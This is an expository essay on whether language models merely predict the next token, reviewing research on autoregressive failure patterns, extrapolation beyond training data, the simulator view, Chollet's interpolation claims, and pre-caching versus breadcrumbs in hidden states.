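Goldstein and Levinstein are also much more confident about representation than about action. Coding agents, models that use software tools over many steps, often write out a list of steps and follow it. But their goals come from the user's prompt, they typically start each session with no memory of the last, and a small change of wording can change what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether these agents have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

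### The marks that prediction leaves

The training objective is still relevant. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used it to predict where language models would fail, and their predictions were correct.

They reasoned by analogy with biology. Clark's nutcrackers live on thousands of seeds that they bury and later dig up, so they should have good spatial memory, and they do better on memory tests than related birds that store less. Humans get back pain partly because the mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs. Similarly, a model trained to predict internet text should show traces of that training when people use it for something else. It should do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if the task has exactly one right answer and probability shouldn't matter.

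One of their tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. Bayes' rule shows why likely answers might have an advantage:

P(decoding | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | decoding) × P(decoding)

If a network applied the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every decoding but the correct one, and the second wouldn't matter. Suppose instead that the network is slightly uncertain, so the cipher text fits the correct sentence only nine times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is a hundred times more common in ordinary writing, it comes out as more probable, by 100 to 9. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it calculated these two factors separately, not that it does.

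They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ordinary sentences from a news site and on unlikely ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They also compared common tasks with rare ones of equal difficulty. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | likely answer: 51% | unlikely answer: 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | likely answer: 97% | unlikely answer: 53% |
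| Translating into Pig Latin | common variant: 42% | rare variant: 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | likely input: 21% | unlikely input: 11% |

Given a message in a cipher with a shift of 12, which is far rarer online than a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. Trouble with spelling doesn't explain the cipher results, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a thousand test words correctly.

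In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems had reduced these effects in OpenAI's o1 but had not removed them. On most rare tasks, o1 did about as well as on the common versions. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more tokens than with first letters.

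Other researchers have found similar problems in later reasoning models. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), QwQ-32B correctly decoded messages into nonsense words, then kept rechecking them until it ran out of tokens. DeepSeek's R1 worked through an encoding task correctly but wrote the wrong final answer in all five attempts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that automatically generated strategies improved accuracy most on the less common shifts, possibly because they included instructions for wrapping around from one end of the alphabet to the other. These models are all several generations old, and current ones may show much less of the effect.

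The results are good evidence that the training objective affects which tasks are easy for a model, but poor evidence that the model only produces likely text. A system that only did that would almost never decode unlikely scrambled sentences, such as the one about dogs and jungles, but GPT-4 decoded 13% of them. McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that they are claiming some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them.

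### Names that assume too much

A more cautious objection to words like "plan" doesn't depend on the argument from training. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND implies that it understands something before anyone has shown that it does. McDermott recommended calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) applies the complaint to "reasoning" and "thinking" in today's models. Someone could also object that "plan" refers to a human activity that may have no counterpart in the network, and prefer "next-word sampler", which describes what the program demonstrably does.

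Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher the magazine interviewed, suspects that even reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. If he is right, the text a model writes before its answer helps the way mumbling to oneself can jog the memory, and it need not describe any real steps. His group found in 2025 that replacing correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati acknowledges what the models achieve, and he called these "wondrous times" when asked about the geometry problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that some of the best-known negative results came from a quirk in models that are now obsolete.

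McDermott's advice is sound, but it applies to both sides. "Retrieval" also names a process that nobody has fully traced, as does "just predicting" when it describes the inside of a network. Researchers could give a hidden state a neutral name like G0034, then test whether it represents a word the model will write later and whether changing it changes that word. If it does, people can use that evidence to debate what to call it.

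### Where the argument fails

The argument is valid only if "only predicts tokens" means the same thing in the second and third premises, but no single meaning makes both premises true.

"Only a predictor" might describe the model's output. Every forward pass of a language model yields a next-token distribution and nothing else, so in this sense the model does only predict tokens. On this reading, the third premise has no support, because a complex process can produce a simple output.

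Or it might describe the computation, meaning that the network only does a shallow matching of words with the words that tend to follow them. A system like that probably wouldn't plan or reason, so the third premise becomes plausible. But the second premise then fails, because training on prediction doesn't guarantee that the computation is shallow. In the line-break study, this training produced a network that counts characters and estimates the space left on the line.

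Someone who calls a language model "just a next-token predictor" is right that it outputs a distribution over next tokens, and that its training objective helps predict where it will make mistakes. They can also argue that fluent text doesn't prove that the model planned it, and that a network that counts characters might still compute each word without representing any later one. Studies of how models write rhymes test this last possibility by looking for the later word in the hidden states.

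## What extrapolation means for a language model

Most of the prompts that people type into a chatbot are new, at least word for word, so the model can't have learned how often each continuation followed them. It still outputs a next-token distribution. People who find "predict" too weak a word for this often say the model extrapolates, or goes beyond its training data.

Extrapolation means going beyond the data, but people differ on where the data ends. Some treat the training examples as points in space, with a boundary around them that a model must cross to extrapolate. Others mean going beyond the kinds of text that the training data represents well. The word can also mean only that a model continues an unfamiliar text by rules it learned from other texts.

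### Outside the convex hull

Someone who knows a child's height at ages four, six and eight interpolates to estimate it at seven and extrapolates to estimate it at twelve. When each example consists of several numbers, the convex hull takes the place of the range from four to eight. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In general, a new point x is in the hull of the training points x₁ to xₙ if it is a weighted average of them:

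x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

where no weight α is negative and the weights sum to 1. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count everything inside the hull as interpolation and everything outside it as extrapolation. They argue that with more than about a hundred dimensions, new points almost never fall inside.

In one dimension, they nearly always do. Draw n numbers independently from the same continuous distribution, then draw one more. Each of the n + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the new one is the smallest with probability 1/(n + 1), and it is the largest with the same probability. It falls outside the range of the others only in those two cases:

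P(outside) = 2/(n + 1)

With nine earlier numbers the chance is one in five, and with 999 it is one in 500.

Now suppose that each example consists of d independent measurements. A new point can be in the hull only if it is within the earlier range on every measurement, which has probability

(1 − 2/(n + 1))ᵈ

With 999 earlier examples, the chance that a new one falls inside the box around the data is 99.8% for one measurement, 82% for a hundred and 14% for a thousand. For a hundred or a thousand measurements, the chance of landing in the hull is far lower, because the hull fills only part of the box. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull tends to zero unless the number of earlier points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion for a hundred dimensions.

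Real data isn't spread evenly through a ball, so they also tested photographs. They ran a million training images through a classifier that represents each one as 512 numbers, then checked how many new images fell in the hull. When they used ten of the 512 numbers, 90% did. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did.

Each of a language model's hidden states consists of thousands of numbers. If these states behave at all like the examples above, trillions of training tokens are far too few to fill the space of possible states, and the model extrapolates on almost every new text, even a slightly reworded weather report.

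### Why critics find this too easy

The hull definition gives a weather report and a proof of a new theorem the same label, so it can't distinguish them. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls computing the hull "ultimately useless" when there are more dimensions than data points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that high-dimensional data requires extrapolation in this sense even when the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Balestriero and colleagues largely agree. They conclude that models perform well outside the hull, so the hull is a poor guide to performance, and they hope for a better geometric definition.

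In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objects that the convex hull was drawn in the wrong space. If a road bends around a lake, a village halfway along it is between the two towns at its ends by road, but not on the straight line joining them. The numbers inside a network can also follow a curve, as they do when Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters.

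Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks, each with a last hidden layer of 128 numbers, to classify handwritten digits and small photographs. A second network, an autoencoder, then compressed those 128 numbers into a few and reconstructed the 128 from the few. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and nearly all the test images fell inside the hull in that compressed space.

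With 16 numbers, about half of the images fell inside the boundary of the training data, so the images inside could be compared with those outside. Being inside did not reliably predict whether the network would classify an image correctly. Distance to the nearest training example was a better predictor. The networks were small image classifiers, so the exact figures are weak evidence about language models, but the result is a good reason to pay more attention to how close a prompt is to the training data than to which side of the boundary it is on.

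### Prompts unlike the training data

Researchers call an input "out of distribution" if it comes from a different distribution than the training examples, and they call the change a distribution shift. Such an input can still lie inside the convex hull of the training examples. If a medical classifier was trained only on infants and adults, a fifteen-year-old patient is out of distribution, although fifteen is between the ages it trained on. The reverse can also happen, since the one number in 500 that falls outside the earlier range still comes from the same distribution.

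The word "prediction" is harder to apply when a language model is given text unlike its training data. Two models that give the same probabilities throughout the training text have the same pretraining loss, however much they disagree elsewhere. For example, someone who sees 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8 by doubling each number, or with 7 by adding one, then two, then three. A loss calculated on the first three numbers would be the same for both rules. A network's output on unfamiliar text depends on its architecture and on which solutions the optimisation procedure tends to find.

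People interested in AI alignment have debated this problem online in terms of GPT-3's "base objective", the objective that training optimised, as opposed to any goal the model might have acquired. One participant asked what it would mean for GPT-3 to do badly by that objective on a new prompt. "Predict the next word" doesn't specify which text the word belongs to. One could add "supposing this is typical internet text from 2019" or, more exactly, "supposing this is a random sample from GPT-3's dataset". The second version describes the training better, but under it a prompt that isn't in the dataset has no right answer. It also seems to rule out, by definition, the possibility that GPT-3 learned the wrong objective and that this showed only on new prompts, because there would be no right objective to compare it with on those prompts.

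Another participant accepted the version about the dataset but denied that it caused a problem. If GPT-3 never trained on a text, there is no fact about what training signal it received from that text. Asking what signal it would have received is asking about an imaginary training run. The participant thought it more useful to ask what kind of model the developers hoped for and why anyone should expect the training to produce it.

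This reply seems right about the loss, and it reveals a worse problem than the lack of a target during generation. A new poem may resemble enough existing poems to give the probabilities a meaning, but a prompt unlike anything in the data lacks even that resemblance. Users may still have a standard of their own. For example, the sum of two particular hundred-digit numbers has one correct value even if nobody has written it down, but arithmetic, rather than the training loss, determines that value.

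### Language models as simulators

According to an influential view in AI alignment, a model trained to predict text is a simulator. Proponents compare it to the laws of physics, which scientists worked out from limited observations but which also apply to situations nobody has observed. Pretraining similarly favours a model that has learned general rules for how texts continue, and such rules can apply to an opening that no one has written before. The prompt sets the starting conditions. Each sampled token changes the conditions slightly, and running the model repeatedly simulates what follows.

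On this view, the characters and events in the text are "simulacra", distinct from the simulator that produces them. Gravity governs a skydiver's fall without sharing the skydiver's aims. Similarly, a model can write a villain's scheme and then the detective's successful investigation without having either character's goals. The villain could therefore be an agent even if the network is not.

Supporters of this view find "interpolation" and "extrapolation" unhelpful because either word can hide what most needs explaining. People can combine familiar words to describe an enormous number of new situations, and a model that has learned how the words combine can continue any of those descriptions.

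One commenter described giving GPT-3 the first two moves of a chess game. GPT-3 continued with legal moves until the thirteenth, when it moved Black's queen to a square occupied by Black's own bishop. The commenter could not find the whole game online. The legal moves suggest that the model had learned a good deal about how chess games go, but the mistake shows that it had not quite learned the rules.

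Defenders of the term "simulator" say they mean only that sampling text is a simulation in which the text is the world. This describes behaviour over a whole text and leaves open how the network computes each word, though the term is easy to misread as a claim that the network contains a working model of the physical world and runs it forward to find the next word. A critic replied that how such models behave is an empirical question, which can't be settled by naming them. The problem of the number sequence also applies here, because several sets of "laws" may fit the training text equally well but imply different continuations of an unfamiliar opening.

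### The claim that models only interpolate

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, has long argued for nearly the opposite view. According to Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning*, a summary of a chapter from Chollet's textbook, real data lies close to surfaces with few dimensions, and a network learns a smooth approximation of such a surface, which lets it interpolate between known points. The network interpolates along the surface rather than in a straight line, so it could interpolate in Chollet's sense while extrapolating in the sense Balestriero and colleagues use.

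In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model is a "big interpolative memory". It stores many small solution programs, and given a school problem about fractions of a class, it fetches the program that fits and puts in the new numbers. Chollet was willing to call this reasoning in a weak sense. In the strong sense, reasoning means building a new program out of pieces of old ones when no stored program fits. ARC puzzles require this kind of reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unfamiliar rule, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Chollet said he would change his mind if he saw models adapt to enough truly novel tasks.

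In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of the puzzles. Chollet said that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence" but say that they still depend on knowing the subject area.

Chollet and colleagues also suspect that the ARC puzzles are no longer entirely new to the models. When they gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of bare digits, without mentioning ARC or any colours, it wrote about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data. It doesn't show that the model recalled its solutions from memory, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much the familiarity helped.

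The interpolation claim has also been a poor basis for predicting what models will be able to do. In an earlier essay on the Keras Blog, *The limitations of deep learning*, Chollet wrote that programming and anything else that requires reasoning was out of reach for deep learning models "no matter how much data you throw ...". Models now write much of the world's new software. Chollet could still be right that they do it by interpolating, but then interpolation can achieve far more than he expected.

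### A test with known training data

Developers rarely publish everything a large model trained on, so it is hard to know whether a task is new to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on strings of letters. The two main operations were "replace", which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and "move", which puts the first letter at the end. Each problem asked for two operations in order, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer. For example, applying replace and then move to APPLE gives NCCYR and then CCYRN.

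On pairs of operations that had been in their training data, the models got everything right. After training only on replace-replace, they got nothing right on pairs that included a move. The most revealing results are from models that had seen both operations, but not in the combination that the test required:

| Training pairs | Test pair | Correct intermediate steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
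| all but move-move | move-move | 100% | 0.01% |
| all but replace-replace | replace-replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace-move | move-replace | 0% | 100% |
| move-replace | replace-move | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models performed the first operation correctly and then seem to have performed the one that followed it in training. In the last two rows, they wrote out the familiar order instead of the requested one, and their answers were right only because both orders give the same result. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four.

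Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem, which says that with high probability

loss on new data ≤ loss on training data + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data

Here B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures the distribution shift as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The theorem guarantees good performance when the shift is small. But once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least B, which no model's loss can exceed anyway. The theorem therefore allows models to fail on very different data but doesn't imply that they will, and the evidence that they fail comes entirely from the experiments.

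Those experiments show that a model can write fluent steps without having learned the intended rule. They are weaker evidence about models trained on ordinary text, which combines words and operations in far more ways. Training does little to teach a model that one move can follow another if the data contains no such examples, because "after a move, replace" fits that data perfectly. The models also learned the missing pairs quickly when the researchers fine-tuned them on data that included about 0.015% of unseen examples. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models need similar patterns in their data, but it could also mean that the models had already learned most of the rule.

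Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the same kind of data, so size alone doesn't explain the failures. The researchers acknowledge that their artificial setting may not capture the richness of natural language.

### A disproof that nobody had written

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured, roughly, that no arrangement does much better than a suitably scaled square grid. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (May 2026) in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

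The philosopher Toby Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, divides the space outside the hull in two. Extrapolation goes further in directions in which the data already varies, and "hyperpolation" goes in a new direction. For example, the edge of a lamp's light on a wall can follow the curve √(x² + 1). Someone who sees only the wall might realise that this curve is a slice through a cone, √(x² + y²), at y = 1, and so work out where the light falls in the rest of the room. Ord suggested that AI systems were poor at this kind of step, citing as evidence that no foundation model seemed to have produced a new result in mathematics or science. That evidence is now out of date. It is harder to say whether the disproof counts as hyperpolation, because nobody has specified the dimensions along which mathematical ideas vary.

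The disproof counts against the claim that models only interpolate. The model can't have reproduced it from memory, since the literature contained the conjecture but no disproof. Chollet described reasoning in the strong sense as building something new out of existing pieces, so the disproof qualifies even if the model only combined existing techniques. If such combination is also interpolation, then most of what human mathematicians do is interpolation too.

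"Extrapolation" fits better but doesn't explain much more. In the convex-hull sense, it applies equally to the weather report and the disproof. It is unclear whether the disproof was out of distribution, because its conclusion was new but its methods may have resembled much published mathematics. The most natural description is that the model applied rules of mathematical argument, learned from other proofs, to a question nobody had settled. But those rules permit an enormous number of next steps, nearly all of them useless, and this description doesn't explain how the model found the useful ones. The model's training probably also included reinforcement learning, in which case the result doesn't show what next-token training can achieve by itself.

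### What the word explains

"Prediction" describes both a model reciting a famous speech and one continuing a sentence that nobody has written before. "Extrapolation" distinguishes the two because it depends on how the prompt compares with the training data. This comparison helps explain why a model can predict new documents from familiar sources very well but fail when a string is one letter longer than usual. It also explains why a low training loss does not guarantee a good answer to an unusual question.

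A model's answer can be an extrapolation regardless of how the model computed it. A network might adapt the nearest example it has learned, or it might apply a general rule, and on many prompts both methods would give the same next token. Suppose someone invents a verse form and asks a model for a poem in it. The model could choose each word as it comes and find a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. Either way, the poem would go beyond the training data.

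## Why the next token can depend on later ones

A model that chose a rhyme first and then wrote a line to end on it would be using a later word to decide on earlier ones. This is compatible with next-token prediction, because the correct probability for the next token often depends on the words that could come after it.

### One article and three professions

Suppose a text begins "Someone who handles financial records is" and can continue in only three ways: "an accountant" with probability 0.6, "a bookkeeper" with probability 0.3, and "an auditor" with probability 0.1. The next token is the article, and its probabilities follow from those of the professions:

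P(an) = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7

P(a) = 0.3

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word, so the article's probability depends on a word that comes after it. Suppose the next word is one of three professions, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and only the first and third start with a vowel sound. Then "an" should get 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Statisticians call this kind of sum marginalisation.

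The pretraining loss at this position scores only the article, but it still penalises a model that doesn't use the professions to predict it. On texts like this one, a model that always gave "an" a probability of 0.2, because "a" is more common in English, would have a higher average loss than a model that gave it 0.7.

Drawing "an" rules out "bookkeeper" and leaves "accountant" with a probability of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and "auditor" with the remaining 0.14. Drawing "a", which has a probability of 0.3, leaves only "bookkeeper". The article's probabilities therefore reflect all three professions, even if the model has not picked one of them.

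### The value of everything that could follow

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from one article to whole texts. Energy-based models give a single score to each complete response, and a softmax over all possible responses turns these scores into probabilities. If the three professions score 1.79, 1.10 and 0, raising e to those powers gives weights of about 6, 3 and 1, and so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again. An energy-based model therefore takes the whole response into account, but there are usually far too many possible responses to add up all their weights.

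A language model scores one token at a time. Blondel and colleagues proved that its scores can give exactly the same probabilities for complete responses, provided that the logit of each candidate token y after a text s is

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

where

V(s) = log Σⱼ exp(q(s, j))

The first term, r, is an immediate score for adding the token. The second, V, is the "soft value" of all the ways the text could continue from there. The sum runs over every possible next token j. A token that ends the text has no V term, because nothing follows it.

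If the articles in the example have immediate scores of zero, only the professions contribute to the score. The soft value is then log(6 + 1), or 1.95, after "an" and log 3, or 1.10, after "a". The softmax function turns these two logits into 7/10 and 3/10, the same probabilities as before.

The value is "soft" because it counts every continuation, not only the best one. The best continuation after "an" scores 1.79, and the possibility of "auditor" raises the value to 1.95. Ten mediocre continuations, each with a weight of 1, would give a token a higher soft value than one good continuation with a weight of 6.

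Each soft value depends on the logits one token later, which depend on the soft values after that, and so on to the end of the text. The number of steps needed to work backwards through them all grows exponentially with the length of the response. Training on text avoids this calculation. Blondel and colleagues show that a model can reach the lowest possible next-token loss only if its logits include the correct soft values, even though teacher forcing scores one token at a time. They also trained tiny next-token and energy-based models, with vocabularies small enough and texts short enough to calculate everything exactly, and both kinds reached the same minimum loss.

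The proof treats the model as a table that can hold any score for any text, and it assumes that training finds the best table. A real network has to estimate the value of every possible future from only the text so far, and Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to learn. They prove a limit on the effect of small errors in the logits, but that limit grows in proportion to the length of the response.

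The equation also doesn't specify how a network reaches the right answer. To give "an" a probability of 0.7, a network could represent the three professions and add up their probabilities. It could also have learned that "an" follows descriptions like this one 70% of the time, and represent no profession until after the article. Both networks would satisfy the equation, so only experiments on hidden states can show whether a real model represents "accountant" before the article.

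### How training can reward preparation

A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute at each position. It could do more computation for a difficult token by starting at earlier positions, since attention lets later positions use the earlier hidden states. Pretraining can produce this behavior, even though the loss scores each next-token distribution on a single token.

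To decide how to adjust the weights, the optimisation procedure calculates a gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each weight on the total loss. Suppose that attention carries information from position 5 to position 9. What the weights do at position 5 then affects the loss at position 9 as well. For any position i in a text of n tokens,

effect of the weights at i = effect on loss i + effect on loss i+1 + … + effect on loss n

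Training can make the hidden state at position 5 more useful for the prediction at position 9, even if this doesn't improve the prediction at position 5. Teacher forcing doesn't prevent this, because it supplies the true earlier tokens but the network still computes its own hidden states.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations for why hidden states contain information that helps predict later tokens. In the pre-caching hypothesis, the network computes something at one position because it will help at later positions, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. In the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

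Suppose a network represents "accountant" at the word "is", where the profession matters for choosing the article. If the network uses that representation at the next position to produce "accountant", the representation is a breadcrumb. It would be pre-caching if the network had already computed the profession at "financial", where it only had to predict "records".

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues used "myopic training", which leaves out of the gradient any effect that the computation at one position has on the loss at later positions. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts them to help later positions. They call the resulting increase in loss the myopia gap.

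The first experiment used a task in which preparing for later outputs helps. At every position, a small two-layer transformer receives a random number and a switch. It has to output the current number if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x if the switch is on. The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, but computing it straight away makes later sums much easier. The first layer can compute one sine at each position, and the second layer can add up ten of them. Without this preparation, the second layer has to compute all ten sines and their sum at once.

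The table gives the loss for different probabilities that the switch is on. Each loss is divided by that probability so that the rows are comparable. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

| Probability that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The ordinary model learned to compute sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, a rate at which about 90% of the sines never contribute to any answer. Probes found the sine of the current number in the first layer's output and the earlier sines only in the second layer's, which is what the efficient method would produce. The probes couldn't have computed the sines themselves, because they were linear and sin(10x) has almost no linear relationship with x.

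Ordinary text gave a much smaller gap. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, and got these losses:

- 3.28 with ordinary training;
- 3.40 with myopic training;
- 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier hidden states at all.

Reading earlier positions therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 1.93 of that reduction. Most of the benefit seems to have come from breadcrumbs. Another model read the ordinary model's hidden states for earlier positions but was trained only to predict the immediate next token. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model was giving up very little on the current token to prepare for later ones.

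A second experiment repeated the comparison with Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Pre-caching mattered more in the larger models. But these models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so the experiment measured what they lost when their training continued myopically. The sequences in both experiments were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for preparation to help. Today's leading models are far larger and handle far longer texts, so the GPT-2 result is mostly of historical interest.

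### Where a "useless" feature comes from

Circuit sharing, like pre-caching, can give a hidden state information that its own next-token prediction doesn't need. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) use the term in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* for an effect of using the same weights at every position. If a network learns to compute something at position 20, where the result helps immediately, it will tend to compute it at position 5 as well.

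For any chosen hidden state, they split the gradient into three parts that add up to the whole:

- the direct part, which passes through that hidden state to the prediction of the next token;
- the pre-cached part, which passes through it to predictions of later tokens;
- the shared part, which doesn't pass through it at all but still changes the weights that compute it.

They tested this on two toy tasks. In one, a sequence begins with random tokens and continues with whichever token was most frequent among them. Keeping track of the most frequent token doesn't help the network predict the random part, since random tokens are unpredictable, but the network needs it to predict what follows. In the harder task, the continuation consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the random part. To solve it, the network has to mark every position right after an "A", then collect the tokens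 at those positions.

Myopic training blocked pre-caching, and using separate weights for the random part and the continuation blocked circuit sharing. Either change made the useful information harder to read from the hidden states in the random part, and making both changes had the largest effect. Models without pre-caching couldn't learn the harder task at all.

That result also shows that pre-caching need not involve anticipating a particular word. The mark "the previous token was A" describes the past, and the network stores it for later use. A large myopia gap shows that earlier positions compute information that helps later ones, but not that any position represents a later word.

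Rofin and colleagues next trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, which correspond to perplexities of about 13 and 27. They conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching, although a higher loss is only an indirect sign of incoherence. Parts of speech and grammatical roles were about equally easy to read from both kinds of model, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching. The models' information about how far into the story a token came did depend on pre-caching, and this dependence developed partway through training.

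The gap of 0.76 in these tiny models is much larger than the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found in a GPT-2 model, which makes it hard to conclude that pre-caching simply increases with size. The models learned from different texts, so the kind of text may matter as much as the number of weights.

The same analysis can help explain how a model trained on the board game Othello represents the board, but it requires retraining the model and following each feature as it develops, which would be impractical for a large language model. For Gemma 2, an open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues instead removed one sparse feature at a time from a hidden state and measured how much the next-token distributions changed. They divided the total change at later positions by the change in the immediate prediction. A high ratio suggests that the model mainly uses the feature to predict later tokens.

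Features related to code and other formal text were especially common at both extremes of this ratio. Steering the model with high-ratio features made it write more code and punctuation. This fits the idea that formal text needs more preparation, since writing a program requires keeping track of things like open brackets.

Rofin and colleagues' most surprising result concerns look-ahead, the ability to partly predict later tokens from a current hidden state. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further on and checked which features the maps relied on. If pre-caching were the main source of look-ahead, the maps should have relied most on high-ratio features. But the correlation between a feature's ratio and its contribution was negative, so features that served the immediate next token contributed more. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs over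 implicit planning.

The correlation across thousands of features is good evidence about the typical feature, but it could easily miss a few that represent a rhyme or the end of a sentence. The result does show that decoding a later word from a hidden state doesn't prove that the network stored the word for later use.

### A path that next-token training fails to learn

Training can reward preparation without managing to teach it. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrate this with a small path-finding puzzle. Several paths lead out from a central node, and the model has to write down the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose the two paths are

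3 → 6 → 8 → 0 and 3 → 7 → 5 → 2

The prompt lists the links in random order ("8 0, 3 7, 5 2, 6 8, 3 6, 7 5") and gives 3 as the start and 0 as the goal. The answer is "3 6 8 0". Every puzzle uses new numbers, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

Only the first step requires a choice. A model could make it by exploring both paths, but working backwards from 0 is easier. Only 8 leads to 0, only 6 leads to 8, and 6 is next to the start. The correct next-token distribution after the initial 3 therefore gives 6 a probability of 1 because of the 8 and 0 that come later in the answer.

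Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 puzzles with teacher forcing. They argue that the training fails in the following way:

1. To predict the 8, the model sees the true answer so far, "3 6". It can find the link that begins with 6 and copy the other number. The same trick gives the 0 after the 8, and it requires no knowledge of the goal.
2. The model learns this trick quickly. Its loss on the later tokens falls to almost nothing, so they no longer teach it anything about finding a path.
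3. The only remaining lesson comes from the first choice. To get it right in general, the model has to chain several backward steps together inside the network, and it gets no credit for a chain that is only partly right.
4. The model memorises the first choice in each training puzzle. On a new puzzle it picks a path at random and follows it to the end.

They call the trick the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. A rough calculation shows why the third stage is so difficult. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, a learner that can check each step separately has 50 possibilities to try, while one that finds out only whether the whole chain works has 100,000 (10⁵).

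The models fitted their training data perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, their accuracy was about the same as random guessing, or 1/d, where d is the number of paths. This happened with transformers trained from scratch, with a pretrained GPT-2 and with Mamba, a different type of network. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, even if it was wrong.

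Reversing the answers removed the difficult choice. Models trained to write "0 8 6 3" learned the task far better, and even those trained from scratch could solve it. In another test, blanks replaced the true earlier answer tokens, so the models had nothing to copy from. This usually made training too hard, but on some of the easier puzzles the models learned the complete path. They learned its later tokens first, which suggests that they were working backwards from the goal.

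In this failure, the model never learned the right probability for the crucial token. This is different from small errors building up over a long text. If a model usually gives good next-token probabilities, a program could detect its occasional mistakes and go back to correct them.

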